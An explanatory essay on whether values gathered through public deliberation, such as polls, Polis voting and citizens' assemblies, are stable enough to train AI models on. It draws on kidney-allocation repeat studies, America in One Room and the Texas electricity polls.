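# How stable are values elicited through public deliberation for AI training?

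## What deliberated values are, and what would make them stable

Public deliberation for AI training means asking ordinary people how an AI model should behave, letting them weigh information and other people's arguments before they answer, and using the answers to shape the model. The models are mostly language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A deliberated value is a view about good behaviour that someone holds at the end of this process, for instance that a chatbot should set out both sides of a political dispute when a user asks about one.

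The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988, and the Canadian province of British Columbia held the first citizens' assembly in 2004. AI developers began to experiment with public input to model behaviour in 2023. In politics, a panel (the people who take part in one exercise) usually advises a parliament, which then decides. But a developer who trains a model on a panel's answers builds them into every conversation the model has. The developer therefore has good reason to ask whether a different panel or a different wording of the question would have produced the opposite answer.

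### Why developers ask the public

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides the problem of making AI behave well into a technical part and a normative part. Roughly, the technical part is how to make a model do what its developers intend, and the normative part is what they should intend. Engineers have no special authority over the normative part. Anthropic, which develops Claude, said that writing its own list of principles had shown the "outsized role" developers play in choosing a model's values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

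There is also evidence that models developed without public input reflect a narrow range of values. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that leading models reflect a relatively limited set of human values. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues write that the people a model might harm are well placed to recognise the harm. They also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that since people will not agree on the true moral theory, developers should look for principles that emerge from a fair procedure, one that gives no party an arbitrary advantage.

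These reasons require different degrees of stability. An unstable result can still be legitimate if the aim is a fair procedure. A close election is binding even though better weather might have reversed it, because everyone entitled to vote had the chance. But if the aim is to find out what the public wants, a result that changes when the process is repeated is a failed measurement. Most public input to AI has this second aim in practice, whatever its organisers intend, because a few hundred participants stand in for millions of people who had no vote. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* warns that some procedures are democratic in name only, and reports an argument by Schuster and Kilov that all the current proposals are. One alternative is to ask experts. Anthropic has held conversations with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, and hopes these may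 inform the values it trains into Claude.

### Four ways of asking

| Format | What participants do | Size and length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Answer fixed questions alone | Often about 1,000 people, for minutes | Percentages |
| Online voting without discussion | Vote on short statements and add their own | Any number, for minutes | Statements ranked by support |
| Deliberative poll | Answer a survey, read balanced material, talk in small groups, question experts, answer again | 226 people, 1.6 days | Opinions before and after |
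| Citizens' assembly | Hear evidence, discuss it, draft and vote on proposals | 90 people, 18.8 days spread over 47 weeks | Written recommendations |

The figures for deliberative polls and assemblies are averages from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a study of exercises that public authorities commissioned up to 2020.

A survey is the cheapest of the four. Anthropic has run one on Americans' attitudes to AI, and found broad agreement across party, region and education on most questions. The standard criticism of surveys is that respondents have had no reason to think about the issues. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the results as "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines" and attributes them to rational ignorance, meaning that one person's opinion has so little effect that studying the issue is not worth the effort.

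Online voting lets participants set part of the agenda. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform of the same name on which the convener (whoever sets the question, invites the participants and decides what happens to the result) posts a prompt and usually a few seed statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on. The software then places people with similar voting records close together on a two-dimensional map and divides them into two to five opinion groups. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies these shares together to get the group-aware consensus. If 90% of one group and 80% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while a statement with 100% and 30% agreement scores 0.30, however large the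 first group is.

In a glossary on citizen participation, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, contrasts deliberation with settings where people state opinions without first learning anything or having to listen to others. Polis voting is closer to those settings, although several authors call it online deliberation. Participants read other people's statements but cannot reply or ask what the writers meant. Huang and colleagues, who used Polis to gather principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans, suggest that real discussion might have produced a more reflective result. OpenAI's participants also worked alone, so neither exercise produced deliberated values in the strict sense.

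In a deliberative poll, as Stanford University describes it, researchers survey a random sample, send out balanced briefing materials, and bring the participants together for a weekend. Small groups with trained moderators work out questions to put to competing experts, and then everyone answers the original survey again. Opinions can change a lot. In London in 2010, support for making members of parliament disclose their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. Stanford presents such changes as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed. Because that claim covers people who never attended, it can hold only if another sample, after another weekend, would have changed its opinions in much the same way.

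A citizens' assembly has fewer members and far more time. The organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, region and similar characteristics. Members hear experts and interested parties and can usually ask for more witnesses. With help from facilitators (the people, or sometimes programs, that run a discussion), they draft recommendations and vote on them. Dissenters often write a minority report. The Irish assembly of 2016–2018, for example, made recommendations on abortion that led to a referendum.

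Česnulaitytė notes that the deliberative poll is rigid and that participants cannot alter the process. This is an advantage for studying stability, since a second poll can repeat the procedure of the first, whereas two assemblies on the same question could call different witnesses and so have different debates.

### How answers become a training signal

A developer cannot train a model directly on a percentage or a report. The public's answers first have to become a training target, which can be principles, rankings or scores that training pushes the model's behaviour towards. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines an "alignment target" as a data structure that a developer can turn into a function for training to optimise. Public input can become a training target in three main ways.

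With rankings, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a single score. Under the usual formula (the Bradley–Terry model), the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If 55% of people prefer A, its fitted score is about 0.2 higher than B's. If 48% do, it is about 0.08 lower. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that in practice the rankings come from a small set of paid contractors, and that nobody can easily trace how one comparison affected the finished model.

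In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution, and a language model applies it. According to Fortune (2026), the model criticises and revises its own answers in light of the principles. A model also compares pairs of answers against a principle, and the developer trains on those comparisons instead of human ones. The public can contribute when the developer writes the list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution makes public debate more feasible, since people can read and dispute a principle far more easily than a mass of contractors' choices. Klingefjord and colleagues see vagueness as the main weakness, because several principles may apply to one answer and the list does not establish which takes priority.

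Both leading developers now use long written documents in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training, and OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target that it trains models towards and evaluates them against.

Rubrics are lists of criteria for one particular prompt. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate criteria such as "present both pros and cons" from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and to add their own. To score an answer, they took each criterion that the answer met and multiplied its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. They added up the results and divided by the highest achievable total. They used the scores to compare finished models, but a developer could use them as the reward in training.

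### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean several things here, and a result may have one kind of stability without the others.

- **Over time:** the same person gives the same answer when asked again later.
- **Across panels:** a fresh panel put through the same process reaches the same result.
- **Across procedures:** the result survives reasonable changes in framing (the wording, context and emphasis of the question), in facilitation, or in the method of adding up the answers.
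- **Through training:** the model that comes out behaves as the participants meant it to.

Stability over time concerns whether individuals keep the same views, and the total can stay the same even when they don't. If 60 of 100 people favour a rule in March and 60 favour it in June, perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps 15 people switched each way. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by asking the same people repeatedly, as they have done with dilemmas about who should receive a donated kidney.

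The obvious way to test whether values are stable across panels is to hold the exercise twice, but conveners of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls seldom do. In Česnulaitytė's data, the six citizens' assemblies had one panel each, and the 14 deliberative polls had 15 panels in total. Some shorter formats use several panels per exercise. The German planning cell, with about 24 people, had 247 panels in 57 exercises, though parallel cells sometimes take different parts of a problem. Citizens' dialogues, which often last two days, had 112 panels in 38 exercises. Assemblies probably go unrepeated because of cost, since few governments will pay for a second 47-week assembly to check the first.

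Stability across procedures can fail at steps that seem minor. Suppose 85% of every opinion group supports a Polis statement. Its group-aware consensus is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, with two groups and 0.61 with three. A cut-off at 0.7 would admit the statement in the first case and exclude it in the second, even though the votes are the same. The choice of scoring rule can likewise change which rubric criterion ranks first. Suppose 16 people give one criterion an average of +6, and a single participant writes another and rates it +10. A plain average puts the lone participant's criterion ahead, 10 to 6. The rule that Hitzig and colleagues chose multiplies the average by the fourth root of the number of raters, which is 2 for 16 people, so the shared criterion leads by 12 to 10. Both rules are defensible. Automated summaries can also affect the result. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation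 at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that summaries written by language models underrepresent minority views and vary with the order in which the contributions are entered.

The fourth kind, stability through training, has no counterpart in ordinary opinion research. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control of AI depends partly on how public input translates into influence over outcomes, and small changes in translation can matter. Huang and colleagues turned the public's "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful", because Constitutional AI needs instructions for comparing answers. Someone who agreed with the first sentence may have wanted only a minimum standard of courtesy, but the second always favours the more respectful answer. If the input is rankings instead, and 55% of people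 prefer answer A, training that simply maximises the score will produce A every time, and the model's behaviour will not reflect the other 45%. Developers usually soften this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but how much of the split survives then depends on engineering settings that no participant voted on.

### Noise, reasons and pressure

Stability alone does not make deliberation worthwhile. A process in which nobody changed their mind would score perfectly on the first test, but there would be little point in holding it. The fall from 89% to 59% in London is not in itself evidence of instability, but it would be if a second London sample, given the same materials, had stayed at 89%.

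People's answers can change because of noise or because they change their minds for good reasons. Noise arises when a person misreads the question, hits the wrong button, or has no settled view and picks something. A person might change their mind for good reasons after learning what a policy costs or hearing from someone it would affect. Noise has no consistent direction in individuals, but it does not cancel out in the total. Suppose 70% of people favour a rule and everyone has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer by accident. The recorded support is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. If discussion then makes people answer carefully, recorded support rises to 70% although nobody has changed their mind. Some of the movement in deliberative polls may be of this kind, which would be an argument in favour of deliberation.

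Pressure is harder to deal with, because it too moves people in a consistent direction. A confident speaker or a slanted briefing can shift a whole room. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) defends the deliberative poll on the ground that its participants meet opposing views and balanced experts, and so change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they endorse. This plausibly describes the design, but whether a given poll lived up to it is an empirical question. The paper also cautions that chatbots may lead people to the same views as deliberation by quite different means.

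Researchers can check indirectly whether good arguments or pressure caused a shift in participants' views. If good arguments caused it, the shift should recur in a new panel that hears the same arguments under a different facilitator, and it should be larger among people who learned more. If pressure caused it, the shift should depend on who facilitates or dominates the discussion. Persistence is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can keep a view they were pushed into and can drop a well-reasoned one when the facts change.

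### How far chance alone can move a panel of 100

Some instability comes from the size of the panel, and we can estimate how much with simple arithmetic. Suppose 55% of the public would favour a rule, and a convener draws 100 people at random.

If each supporter counts as 1 and each opponent as 0, the average for one randomly drawn person is 0.55. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that figure, is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. When people answer independently, their variances add, so the number of supporters on a panel of 100 has a variance of 24.75. The square root of this is just under 5 people, so the standard error, the typical distance between the panel's result and the true level of support, is about 5 percentage points.

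A true majority of 55% is 5 points above half, or one standard error. On a bell curve about 16% of outcomes fall more than one standard error below the centre, so the panel has roughly a 16% chance of showing less than half in favour. (Counting heads exactly, the chance of 49 or fewer supporters is about 13%, and a 50–50 tie adds another 5%; the bell curve in effect splits the tie.)

That calculation assumes that the 100 panellists form their views independently. If they deliberate in ten groups of ten, members of a group hear the same anecdotes and the same persuasive people, so their final views become more alike. Suppose the correlation within a group is 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration. If one member ends up in favour, any other member of the group has a 59.5% chance of doing so too, compared with 49.5% if the first ends up against. That difference is too small for anyone in the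 room to notice.

Each person now contributes their own variance plus a tenth of it for each of the nine others in the group, so the total is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it was before. Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. The variance of the head count rises from 24.75 to about 47, and the standard error rises to the square root of 47, about 6.9 points. The 5-point majority is now 0.73 standard errors above half, and the chance that the panel shows less than half rises to about 23%. For this purpose, the 100 people are equivalent to about 53 independent people.

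If two conveners each ran such a panel, their results would fall on opposite sides of 50% about 36% of the time, even with honest organisers and no change in public opinion. This error is much less likely when the margin is larger. If true support were 70%, fewer than one panel in a thousand would show less than half. The error therefore affects contested questions and any item close to a cut-off, but not principles that nearly everyone accepts.

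A larger panel helps only if the influence stays within small groups. Suppose all 100 members hear the same two experts in a plenary session, and the choice of experts, which would differ between assemblies, creates a correlation of 0.1 across the whole panel. The design effect is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, the standard error is about 16 points, and the chance of the wrong majority is 38%. Adding members barely helps, because the standard error never drops below about 15.7 points. The organisers could not detect the problem in their own results, since every member heard the same experts, so they would need a second panel that heard different ones.

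## Asking the same moral question again: the kidney allocation studies

To tell whether discussion changed people's opinions, we need to know how much their answers change without it. The most detailed measurements come from two studies about who should receive a donated kidney. In both, participants working alone chose between pairs of patients and saw some of the same pairs again days later.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

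In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two online experiments, recruiting 30 people for the first and 82 for the second. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten weekday sessions over two weeks. The researchers included only participants who gave at least 300 answers in the analysis, which left 19 in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

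Patients in the second experiment differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, the hours they could work after a transplant, and obesity. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, so a participant who finished the study judged each pair 20 times. To stop participants recognising these pairs, the researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the characteristics. They designed three of the pairs to be easy and three to be controversial.

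The studies measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match the answer they gave more often. Someone who chooses patient A 8 times out of 10 scores 80%, and the lowest possible score is 50%. Average stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the controversial ones. Although nobody had given the participants new facts or arguments, only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six.

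Even with an average of 86%, participants would often contradict themselves. Someone who chooses patient A 86% of the time would give conflicting answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Some participants were much more consistent than others, and allowing for that lowers the figure to about 20%.

If a convener put one of the controversial pairs to the same 100 people on two different days, about 20 of them would switch. Most of the switches would cancel out, but the number favouring patient A would still typically change by four or five (the square root of 20), almost enough to erase the 55% majority in the earlier example. The 5-point standard error in that example already includes this variation, since it assumes one answer per person. On a question this close, people's inconsistency would account for roughly 40% of the variance, and the convener could reduce that part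 by asking each person several times.

### Close calls and slow answers

To measure how difficult a pair was for each person, Boerstler and colleagues used that person's other choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each characteristic. Adding up the weights gives each patient a priority score, and a small gap between the two scores means a close call. On the controversial pairs, people with a larger gap were more stable (a rank correlation of 0.54). The number of differences between the patients seemed to matter much less. One easy pair differed in all five characteristics, as the controversial pairs did, and its stability was 99%.

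Close calls are the most informative cases to train on, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, but they also get the least reliable answers. Some of this instability may be harmless, since a participant who thinks two patients have an equal claim can pick either one on different days and still have settled values.

The response times don't support haste as an explanation for the inconsistent answers. On all three controversial pairs, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. Misclicks can't explain much either, since a pop-up window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. The slow answers probably reflect difficulty. They provide little evidence about whether deliberation makes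 people less stable, because 14 seconds is hardly enough time to deliberate.

Choices between chatbot answers may be no more stable than choices about kidney allocation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 such comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had first rated one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again 59% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the pattern matches the kidney results.

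### Response stability and model stability

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. The sessions were about 45 hours apart and took 22 minutes on average. People who drop out or fail attention checks are probably less consistent than those who stay, so the results may overstate how consistent the public is.

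Patients now had eight characteristics, including past violent crimes and drinking. In one repeated pair, patient A was obese and had no children to support, no convictions and no drinking habit. Patient B was of normal weight and had three dependent children, two convictions and one drink a day. The patients were otherwise identical. Across the six repeated pairs, answers departed from the person's usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. This measure is again generous, since someone who saw a pair six times and tossed a coin each time would match their own usual choice about 66% of the time on average.

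Response stability covers only the six repeated pairs. To find out whether people's way of deciding had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict that person's choices on 10,000 random pairs, and compared the predictions:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

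If the two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

A score below 1 can occur even if nobody changed their mind, because a model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise. Boerstler and colleagues had estimated the size of this problem by simulating people who followed one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to these simulated people's different sessions agreed on about 89% of pairs. For real participants the figure was about 80%, so around half of the apparent disagreement came from the models' imprecision.

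They also found that models of two different participants agreed on about 73% of pairs, only slightly less than the agreement found when comparing a person with themselves. The real gap is probably wider, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, which made them more precise and raised their agreement.

In the larger study, model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but only slightly (a rank correlation of −0.12).

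### Simpler rules and random variation

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups. "Unstable" therefore means only less stable than the median participant.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with fairly simple rules and simplified them further |
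| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more complex rules and simplified them |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many characteristics, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most characteristics and kept changing their weights |

They measured the complexity of a person's decision rule by how evenly it drew on the eight characteristics, so someone who looks only at life expectancy has a very simple rule. In the two groups with stable answers, people came to rely more heavily on the characteristic that mattered most to them. This move towards simpler decision rules is the first mechanism.

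The second is random variation, and it fits the two groups with unstable answers better. The group of 55 weighed many things, so small fluctuations could change their answers in close cases, but their general approach stayed much the same. The group of 153 is harder to interpret. Their weights changed a great deal, and Keswani and colleagues treat this as a separate pattern, suggesting that these people either judged each case afresh or answered more randomly. They also answered faster than the group of 55. The paper reports a strong rise in their "model shift" over the sessions (a correlation of 0.74), but that measure adds up every change since the first session, so it can never fall and would rise even if their weights changed aimlessly.

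Simplification, the more orderly kind of change, therefore appeared mainly among people whose answers to the repeated pairs changed little. Most of the reversals came from people whose decisions did not shift in any clear direction.

### When to average and when to follow

If a person's answers vary at random, a developer should average them. When someone favours patient A 80% of the time, a single answer will misrepresent their usual preference 20% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers reduces that error to about 10%, and taking the majority of five reduces it to about 6%. If the person has thought about the question and changed their mind, averaging is a mistake because it includes a view they have given up. The developer should give the later answers more weight, or use only those.

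Someone who wavers and someone who has changed their mind can leave the same record. Suppose a participant chooses A, A, A, B, B over five sessions. The majority answer is A and the latest is B. Someone who favours A but wavers could easily produce this sequence, and so could someone who came to favour B after the third session.

Even a clear trend can have two explanations. People may simplify their rules because practice has taught them what they care about, which would be a reason to prefer their later answers. They may also be tired of comparing kidney patients and have stopped reading the whole list, in which case their earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a person's choices alone can't show which explanation applies to them.

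When a small neural network was trained on each person's choices, its error rate in predicting that person's other choices was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as the training data aged.

A third round of questions helps distinguish considered changes from wavering, because a considered change should last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people three times, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five in each of six scenarios. Between the first two rounds, an average of 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Those who had changed were more likely than others to change again in the third round, as we would expect from wavering. People who said they had changed their mind after thinking or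 talking about the scenarios accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. People don't always know why they changed an answer, but for questions like these random variation is the better default assumption.

Averaging removes noise only if the errors are as likely to go one way as the other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Some of this gap may be an artefact, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who discards inconsistent raters may also be discarding a more permissive point of view.

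### Reasons and discussion

Repeated choices also can't reveal the principle behind an answer. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people and gave them two of the pairs that had proved unstable in the earlier work. Most thought that time on the waiting list should count, but for different reasons. Some saw it as a sign of urgency or of how long the patient had suffered, and others thought it fair to serve whoever had waited longest first. These people could make identical choices for five sessions and still disagree about a patient who had joined the list late and was deteriorating fast. A constitution would have to say which principle applies. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview while explaining them.

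Asking people to state their principles doesn't fully solve this, because what they report can differ from what they do. In the larger kidney study, the participants with the most stable answers tended to rate more characteristics as important than they appeared to use in their choices. The difference between groups was borderline, and it disappeared when people ranked the characteristics instead of scoring them.

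Choices people make alone also can't show what they would think after hearing from each other. For *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999) brought together 60 patients from two medical practices in York, in ten small groups that met twice, two weeks apart. At the start, about half wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs. By the end, many no longer did. Across 21 characteristics, participants switched from higher or lower priority to equal priority 105 times, and in the other direction only 17 times.

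Random variation alone is unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, because if people were equally careless both times, about as many would have moved away from equal priority as towards it. But the study had no control group that filled in the questionnaire twice without discussion, so some of the shift may have come from two weeks of reflection or from seeing the questions again. The kidney studies can't serve as that control, because a participant who penalised the heavier drinker in all five sessions would have scored as perfectly stable without hearing an argument against doing so.

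## Do deliberated opinions last and recur? America in One Room and the Texas utility polls

Unlike the York study, the deliberative poll America in One Room (Dallas, September 2019) had a control group, and its organisers questioned the participants again the following year. The best evidence on whether a different panel would have reached the same opinions comes from eight polls about electricity in Texas in the 1990s.

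### A weekend in Dallas

According to *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), the research organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters from a standing national panel, and 523 of them stayed to the end. It also recruited a control group of 844 people, who answered almost the same questions over the same period but received no briefing and joined no discussions. Both groups began by rating 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

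Participants then received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Specialists with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked it for balance. In Dallas, the organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13, which stayed together from Thursday to Sunday. Each issue had a 90-minute group discussion and a 90-minute plenary session, where experts answered the groups' questions. Moderators did not share their opinions. Participants did not vote by show of hands or try to reach a common position. Before going home, they rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire.

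### How far opinions moved

Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extremes. These are the average ratings for six of them:

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
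|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
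| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.50 → 2.96 | 8.10 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Some of these shifts are large. Democrats' support for the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%.

The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, they either converged significantly more than in the control group or, in the case of the trade agreement, ended on the same side. The parties often converged with little compromise. Both became more welcoming to refugees, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further, while both turned against the savings bond, with Democrats moving further.

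Participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved inwards, on average, on all 26 proposals, and on every proposal the two extremes converged significantly more than in the control group. The comparison is needed because people at the ends of the scale can only move inwards, so even careless answers would shift their average that way. Participants also rated the opposing party more warmly on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

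The control group's policy opinions barely moved, so news events and repeated questioning can't explain shifts this large. The comparison doesn't show which part of the weekend caused the shifts, or whether another 500 people would have moved the same way.

### Ten months later

In July 2020 the researchers put the policy questions to both groups again. They reached 491 of the 523 participants and 776 of the 844 controls, so few people had dropped out. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average changed as follows:

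| Issue | Over the weekend | From before the weekend to July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −1.17 | −0.34 |
| Foreign policy | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Economy | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| Health care | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Environment | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| All 26 proposals | −0.27 | −0.09 |

After ten months, about 70% of the shift on immigration had disappeared, as had more than 80% of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy. Health care looks like an exception. But when the researchers compared participants with the control group over the same period, deliberation appeared to have no lasting effect on policy opinions. They did not ask the policy questions again after July 2020.

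Political engagement lasted better. Participants were following the election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. More of them also knew which party controlled each house of Congress. That knowledge had not improved by the end of the weekend, so they probably learned it on their own afterwards.

In October 2020, with 463 participants and 710 controls still answering, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in the presidential race by 28 percentage points among participants and by 4 points in the control group. Deliberation probably explains only part of this difference, because the groups already differed before the weekend. Participants were better educated and about a third of a point more liberal on the policy score, which is more than the average shift during the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues show that these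 differences stayed the same from wave to wave, which rules out uneven dropout as the cause but does not remove the initial imbalance.

They also tried to allow for it by predicting participants' votes with a model fitted to the control group's initial characteristics. The predictions were close for most people but underestimated support for Biden among those on the moderate-to-liberal part of the policy scale, so some effect on voting is plausible. The researchers could trace about 2 percentage points of extra support for Biden to changes in policy opinions over the weekend.

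Fishkin and colleagues argue that the fading of the policy shifts does not undermine the purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to record what people think when the arguments are fresh. They say this record can serve as a recommendation even if memories fade and people return to their usual news sources. That is a reasonable defence if a government acts on the recommendation once. But a developer, or anyone who uses such polls as a standard for judging chatbots, would have to choose between the September and July answers.

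Whether the September or July answers are the better choice depends on why opinions went back. The September answers are better informed if people later forgot the arguments, but the July answers are better informed if people heard good objections during the following year. A bitter election campaign and a pandemic came between the two surveys, and the follow-up can't separate forgetting from persuasion. Researchers could investigate this by giving participants a short refresher and asking them again. If participants returned to their September opinions, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

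### Eight polls about electricity

Texas required its electricity companies to consider customers' preferences when planning future supply. Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies held deliberative polls, each with 170 to 232 participants from the company's service area. In *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999) used the series to test whether results depend on incidental features of a poll, such as an eloquent expert or the order of the topics.

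Many of these features varied. Across the series, 231 experts appeared, 141 of them at only one poll and none at all eight. The poll in Corpus Christi ran from Friday to Sunday, and the others were shorter. The questionnaires differed too, and only the polls in Corpus Christi, Abilene and Shreveport, the first three, asked enough of the same questions for a close comparison. Luskin and colleagues grouped these questions into scales from 0 to 1, with higher numbers meaning more support or importance:

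| Scale | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build fossil fuel plants | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| Import power from elsewhere | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.44 |
| Reduce need through efficiency | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| Use renewable sources | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.66 |
| Competition is good | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.58 → 0.38 |
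| Keep costs low | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.56 |

The direction of change mostly recurred. On eight of the ten scales common to all three polls, every panel moved the same way. If the directions had been random, we would expect such agreement on only two or three scales. On the other two scales, the panel that moved against the rest did so by 0.03 or less. Luskin and colleagues found no question on which two panels moved significantly in opposite directions.

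They also point out that between 32% and 52% of the questions in each of the eight polls showed a significant change. This is much weaker evidence, since two polls could have the same percentage even if opinions moved on different questions or in opposite directions.

The size of the changes was less consistent. All three panels began at 0.30 on importing power, but they ended at 0.37, 0.55 and 0.44. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference of 0.18 between Corpus Christi and Abilene. Even if individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is very wide for a scale from 0 to 1, the standard error of the difference between two such panels would be about 0.05, or about 0.075 allowing for a correlation of 0.1 within discussion groups of 16. The experts in Abilene may have made a better case for imports, or the region may have had more to gain from them. The experts and the region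 both differed from poll to poll, so the results can't separate these explanations.

Results varied most between polls on deregulation. The first three polls covered it only briefly, and all three panels became more sceptical of competition. By the five later polls, deregulation was being debated politically, and the briefings and experts addressed it directly. Support for it rose in some of these later polls and fell in others, mostly by insignificant amounts.

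Whether deliberation raised support for renewable energy depended on the question asked. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that more than half of customers initially wanted their utility to pursue renewables before anything else. This share fell in many of the polls, sometimes sharply, while the share that put efficiency first rose in every one. Participants seem to have learned that wind and solar power could not yet meet all of a utility's needs. But across the eight polls, the share willing to pay something extra each month for renewables rose from 52% to 84%. In Houston, most participants were unwilling to pay more before the weekend, but most were willing to pay at least $6.50 more a month afterwards, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998).

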